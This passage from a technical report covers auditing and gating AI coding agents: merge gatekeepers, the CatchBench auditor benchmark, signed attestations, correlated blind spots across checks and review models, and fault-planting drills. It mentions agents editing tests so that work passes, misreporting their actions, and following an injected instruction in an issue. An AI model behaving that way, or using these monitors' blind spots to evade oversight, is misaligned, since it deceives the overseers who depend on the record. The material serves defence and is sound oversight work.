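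*TLA-Verus* (2026), a system in which agents write proofs about software, has a merge gate of this kind. The agent can't write to the main branch directly and has to ask a gatekeeper program to merge. The gatekeeper requires an accepted review and mechanical checks on the latest commit. It refuses any commit that a check or reviewer has ever rejected, so the agent can't keep requesting reviews of the same commit until one passes. The gatekeeper also controls the signed log of all checks and merges.

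GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* documents a command for checking an agent's runs after deployment. Given a run's number, the command reports which tools the agent used, which servers the firewall blocked, what the agent created and which data is missing. It can also compare runs. One sample configuration opens an issue if a run has newly blocked servers, costs over 20% more than a reference run or uses over 50% more tokens. Such thresholds can reveal a malfunctioning agent, but the theft of a password might barely change a run's cost. There is little research on this stage. Only two of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed were about operations.

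### What each stage can see

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs three kinds of mechanism, which they call detect, enforce and recover. Each has access to different facts. In their example of an office agent that emails customer data to the wrong person, the three would work like this:

- Detect: before deployment, a scan finds that the email tool has no logging and that the customer-record query has no approval step. It can't tell whether the agent will ever send a harmful email.
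- Enforce: during the run, a gate sees the actual draft, can stop it and records the decision. It sees only what passes through it.
- Recover: the next day, the recipient complains, and investigators combine the surviving logs of several systems. They can't restore a field that nobody recorded.

Nian and colleagues argue that audits are still needed even when blocking is reliable, because an allowed action needs a record and a blocked one needs an explanation. Audits can also reveal harmful actions that a gate let through. The gate will have classed those actions as acceptable, so the team will usually need other evidence to discover the mistake.

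The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the three mechanisms are equally valuable. Nian and colleagues judge that enforcement directly supports four of their five conditions for an audit. The exception is responsibility, because a gate can usually identify which agent made a call but not always who delegated the work. A team that can build only one mechanism would therefore do best to start with a gate that also keeps a record.

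### CatchBench: evidence before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well automated auditors do with the evidence available before, during and after a run. Before the run, the auditor is given only the agent's declared task and tools. During the run, it is given the steps so far, and afterwards it is given the complete trace. The benchmark compares 72 methods, from simple rules to language models.

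| Evidence | Question | Data | Measure | Trivial method | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which tools does the task not need? | 1,187 configurations | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 376 coding runs | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Will the run fail? | 660 customer-service runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| After | Did the run fail? | The same coding runs | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
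| After | Did the run fail? | The same customer-service runs | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
| After | Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs | Share correct on first guess | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |

F1 combines precision and recall. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing gets about 0.5. In the first row, the trivial method flags every tool, and in the other rows it guesses at random.

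The first and last rows use different data and measures from the rest, so the table can't show the best time to audit. In one comparison on the coding runs, only the amount of evidence changed, and the same method scored 0.742 with the first quarter of each run and 0.804 with the whole run.

Even this comparison probably makes early warning look easier than it is. The failed coding runs were shorter than the successful ones, and a model that used only the size of the first quarter of each run scored 0.794. That size reveals the run's total length, which a live monitor can't know until the run ends.

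A complete record also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45.2% of the failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have left out useful evidence. Even so, a team that gives a model the full transcript will probably get a wrong first diagnosis about half the time.

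The best method for checking tools before a run did only moderately better than flagging every tool. Some of the scores for these checks were also misleadingly high. In one of the six sources, the tool the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged every later tool got a perfect score without using any information about what the tools did.

CatchBench supports the claim that evidence from different times is suited to different questions. It doesn't test whether a pipeline catches more by combining evidence from all three times. Most of its runs are labelled by whether the agent failed, which is little help in judging how visible a leaked password would be. It is also not an independent test of Nian and colleagues' argument, because the two papers share three authors.

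### From a commit to its evidence

To combine the stages, an auditor has to know which scan, test and approval belong to which change. Timing alone is a poor guide to which records belong together. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found 24 pairs in which one session apparently continued another's work, judging by their shared content. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24. In 95.5% of cases where one session reused another's files or other output, more than ten minutes had passed.

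Explicit identifiers solve this problem. Since March 2026, commits by GitHub's Copilot coding agent have contained a link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The commits list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and GitHub signs them. The link doesn't by itself show that the log is complete or unchanged.

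A stronger method uses in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about how someone produced a piece of software. Each statement, or attestation, has three main parts: a subject identified by a hash, a type, and the claims being made. Xygeni, a security company, lists existing types for vulnerability scans, test results and traces of system events. If every statement about the CSV import names the same commit, an auditor can collect them all by its hash:

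| Statement | Subject | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Commit 4e8b | Run `csv-import-1`, hash of its log, model, tools, person responsible |
| Scan report | Commit 4e8b | Scanner, rules and findings |
| Test result | Commit 4e8b | Tests run, including hidden ones, and their results |
| Merge approval | Commit 4e8b | Maria, time of approval |
| Build provenance | Hash of the released program | Built from commit 4e8b |

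Suppose the released program contains a malicious package. The auditor starts with the program's hash, finds commit 4e8b in the build provenance, and follows the run statement to the log, where step 2.2 records the exact package version and Maria's approval. Maria gave that approval before the commit existed, so it has to refer to the run and the step instead.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for the run statement. After the commit, a program outside the agent's control uploads the session logs and signs a statement containing their hashes. A gate checks the statement before deployment and blocks the commit if evidence is missing. The paper describes a design but doesn't report on its use. Both authors work at JFrog, which sells the kind of registry the design relies on.

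The format also needs stricter rules to support an audit. It requires a responsible owner but makes the list of reviewers optional, so a missing list could mean that nobody reviewed the change or that nobody recorded the review. In the paper's example, the same person is both owner and reviewer. A record with either problem could still have a valid signature.

The highest level of SLSA's *Source*, a standard for managing source code, is stricter and requires two trusted persons to agree to each change on a protected branch. The standard defines a trusted person as a human, so a second agent can't supply the missing approval. It allows exceptions for trusted robots, but only for automation that no single person can influence. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompt would be hard to fit into that category.

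Approvals also have to cover the final version. If Maria approves commit 4e8b and the agent then adds a line, the new commit has a different hash and needs new evidence. Merging can change the hash too, even when the files stay the same, so SLSA lets a statement include a second hash that covers only the files, which can show that the content is identical. *Assay* (2026) ties each test result and review to the code it depends on, so when code changes, only the evidence tied to it lapses.

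### When several checks miss the same fault

Suppose four checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss a fault is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all four checks, while each check still misses 20% overall. Each check must then miss a share *m* of the visible faults, where

0.1 + 0.9*m* = 0.2, so *m* = 1/9, or about 11%.

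If the misses are independent among the visible faults, the four checks together miss

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁴ ≈ 0.1001, or about 10%.

Out of 1,000 faults, about 100 get through instead of one or two. Each check scores the same in both cases, so a team that measures its checks separately would not notice the difference. Adding a fifth check with the same blind spot would barely help, but one that catches half of the faults in that blind spot would cut the share that gets through to about 5%, even if it caught nothing else.

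The calculation assumes that all four checks look for the same faults. In a real pipeline, a dependency scan misses every mistake in the import function's logic, so the team can't multiply its miss rate by the tests' miss rates.

If a team uses one model to write, test and review code, the model may build the same mistaken assumption into both the code and the tests, as with the email rule, and then approve both in review. The pull request would show three successful steps that all depend on that assumption.

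Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested how much it helps to review code with different models. He planted one bug that violated a specialist convention in each of five functions, and had four models review each function five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex each missed the bug 40% of the time, Gemini 20% and Amazon Q 72%. If the misses had been independent, all four models would have missed a bug about 2.3% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.72). But all four missed one of the five bugs in every run, a joint miss rate of 20%. That bug broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Gemini caught the other four bugs every time, so the other three models added nothing to its results.

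Five bugs chosen to be obscure can't establish a general rate, and two of the four models came from the same family. In Zietsman's first experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, so a model can be good at catching ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives broader evidence that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using another company's model for review is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

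For the email rule, the team needs a source of information outside the models, such as a test Maria writes or a reviewer who knows the club. In Zietsman's experiments, tests based on written rules caught every bug, though he had written each test for the bug it caught. The result shows that a test can enforce a stated rule, but a team can still forget to state one.

### Three versions for different risks

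A team should choose its version of the pipeline by what the agent can access. Each version below includes the checks of the versions before it. An agent that can read the developer's cloud credentials needs the last version, even if it is working on an unimportant prototype.

| Version | Added check | Cost | What it catches or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prototype | Sandbox without real credentials | Setup, and occasional requests for access | Damage from mistakes and malicious packages |
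| Private prototype | Lockfile and minimum release age | Fixes arrive a few days late | Malicious releases that registries quickly remove |
| Private prototype | Saved transcript | Storage | Claims in the agent's report that its own log contradicts |
| Production service | Scan before and after each change | False alarms, possibly most of the total | Known patterns, such as a filename that reaches the shell |
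| Production service | Hidden tests and protected original tests | Someone has to write down the rules | Code fitted to visible tests, and the edited email test |
| Production service | Review by a second person | Waiting time and attention | Wrong assumptions that no rule covers |
| Production service | Signed statements for each commit | Key management and log storage | Missing approvals and evidence for the wrong version |
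| Live credentials | Gate before each action | About 8 milliseconds and 1.2% false alarms in Aegis | Harmful actions that a merge review can't undo |
| Live credentials | Rules on data flow | Fewer completed tasks | Private data leaving through permitted tools |
| Live credentials | Recorder outside the sandbox | Slower runs, storage and privacy controls | Actions that the harness omits or misreports |

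For a private prototype, a second reviewer would probably take more effort than recovering from most mistakes, since the developer can delete the project and start again. The sandbox is still worth having because the developer's machine may hold other valuable data. A second reviewer becomes easier to justify when club members start to rely on the service, because a wrong import can then corrupt their records, and they never agreed to that risk.

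The data-flow rules are the hardest to justify. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the rules stopped every counted attack but halved the share of tasks completed. Newer systems do better on some benchmarks, but a team may prefer to split the work between two agents. One could read public issues but would have no credentials. The other could change live data but never read outside text, and a person would have to approve whatever passes between them.

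A failed recorder should stop an agent with live credentials, while work on a prototype can continue.

### Planting faults to test the pipeline

A team can test its pipeline by planting known faults and noting which stage catches each one. For the CSV import, it could use:

- a settings file that gives the agent access to the whole disk
- a harmless package that tries to contact a server the team controls
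- an instruction in an issue to post a fake password
- a change to the email test
- a log from which someone has deleted the last entry.

Some harmless changes should go through the same test. *Assay*, for example, includes a small, honest edit that must pass and a reviewer-refuted change that must fail.

A normal pipeline stops at the first failed check. In the test, every check should examine every fault it could reasonably find, even if an earlier check has caught it, because otherwise the team couldn't tell whether the checks share blind spots. Suppose four code checks examine the same 50 planted faults and each misses ten. If the misses were independent, the expected number of faults missed by all four would be 0.08 (50 × 0.2⁴). If all four miss the same five faults, the team has found a shared blind spot and can look for what those faults have in common.

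Planted faults can be too easy to recognise. CatchBench also includes real runs in which Zhao and colleagues planted faults by changing or removing a link between two steps. In one version, the change broke a pattern that all untouched runs followed, so a simple rule could find every planted fault just by checking for that pattern. They therefore do not count scores on these runs as evidence. Their requirements for a planted fault are useful for any team: it should resemble a documented kind of failure, a person should confirm that it is a real fault, and nothing about how it was made should reveal it.

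If the pipeline catches 60 out of 60 planted faults, its miss rate for similar faults could still be about 5%. The team also can't plant a fault it hasn't thought of. Faults that users or investigators find after deployment are therefore the best additions to the test set, because every check missed them.

### Reconstruction drills

Planted faults test the checks, while a reconstruction drill tests the record. The team picks a merged commit at random and asks someone who wasn't involved to answer a few questions from the stored evidence alone:

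1. Which run produced the commit, and who started it?
2. Which packages did the agent install, and who approved them?
3. Did the agent change any existing tests?
4. Which outside servers did the agent's processes contact?

For each question, the team notes how long the answer took and whether it was correct, wrong or impossible to determine. A wrong answer is worse than none because the team might act on it. To check the answers, the team needs some runs in which it recorded every action independently. It can also use these runs to measure action coverage.

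Nian and colleagues propose that every agent system disclose what happens when logs are missing, and their own example, Aegis, has no built-in way to recover them. Some drills should test this case by withholding one source, such as the transcript, and checking how many answers the service logs and the outside recorder still support. If nobody can then identify who approved the package, that fact was recorded only in the transcript, and the team can start sending a copy elsewhere.
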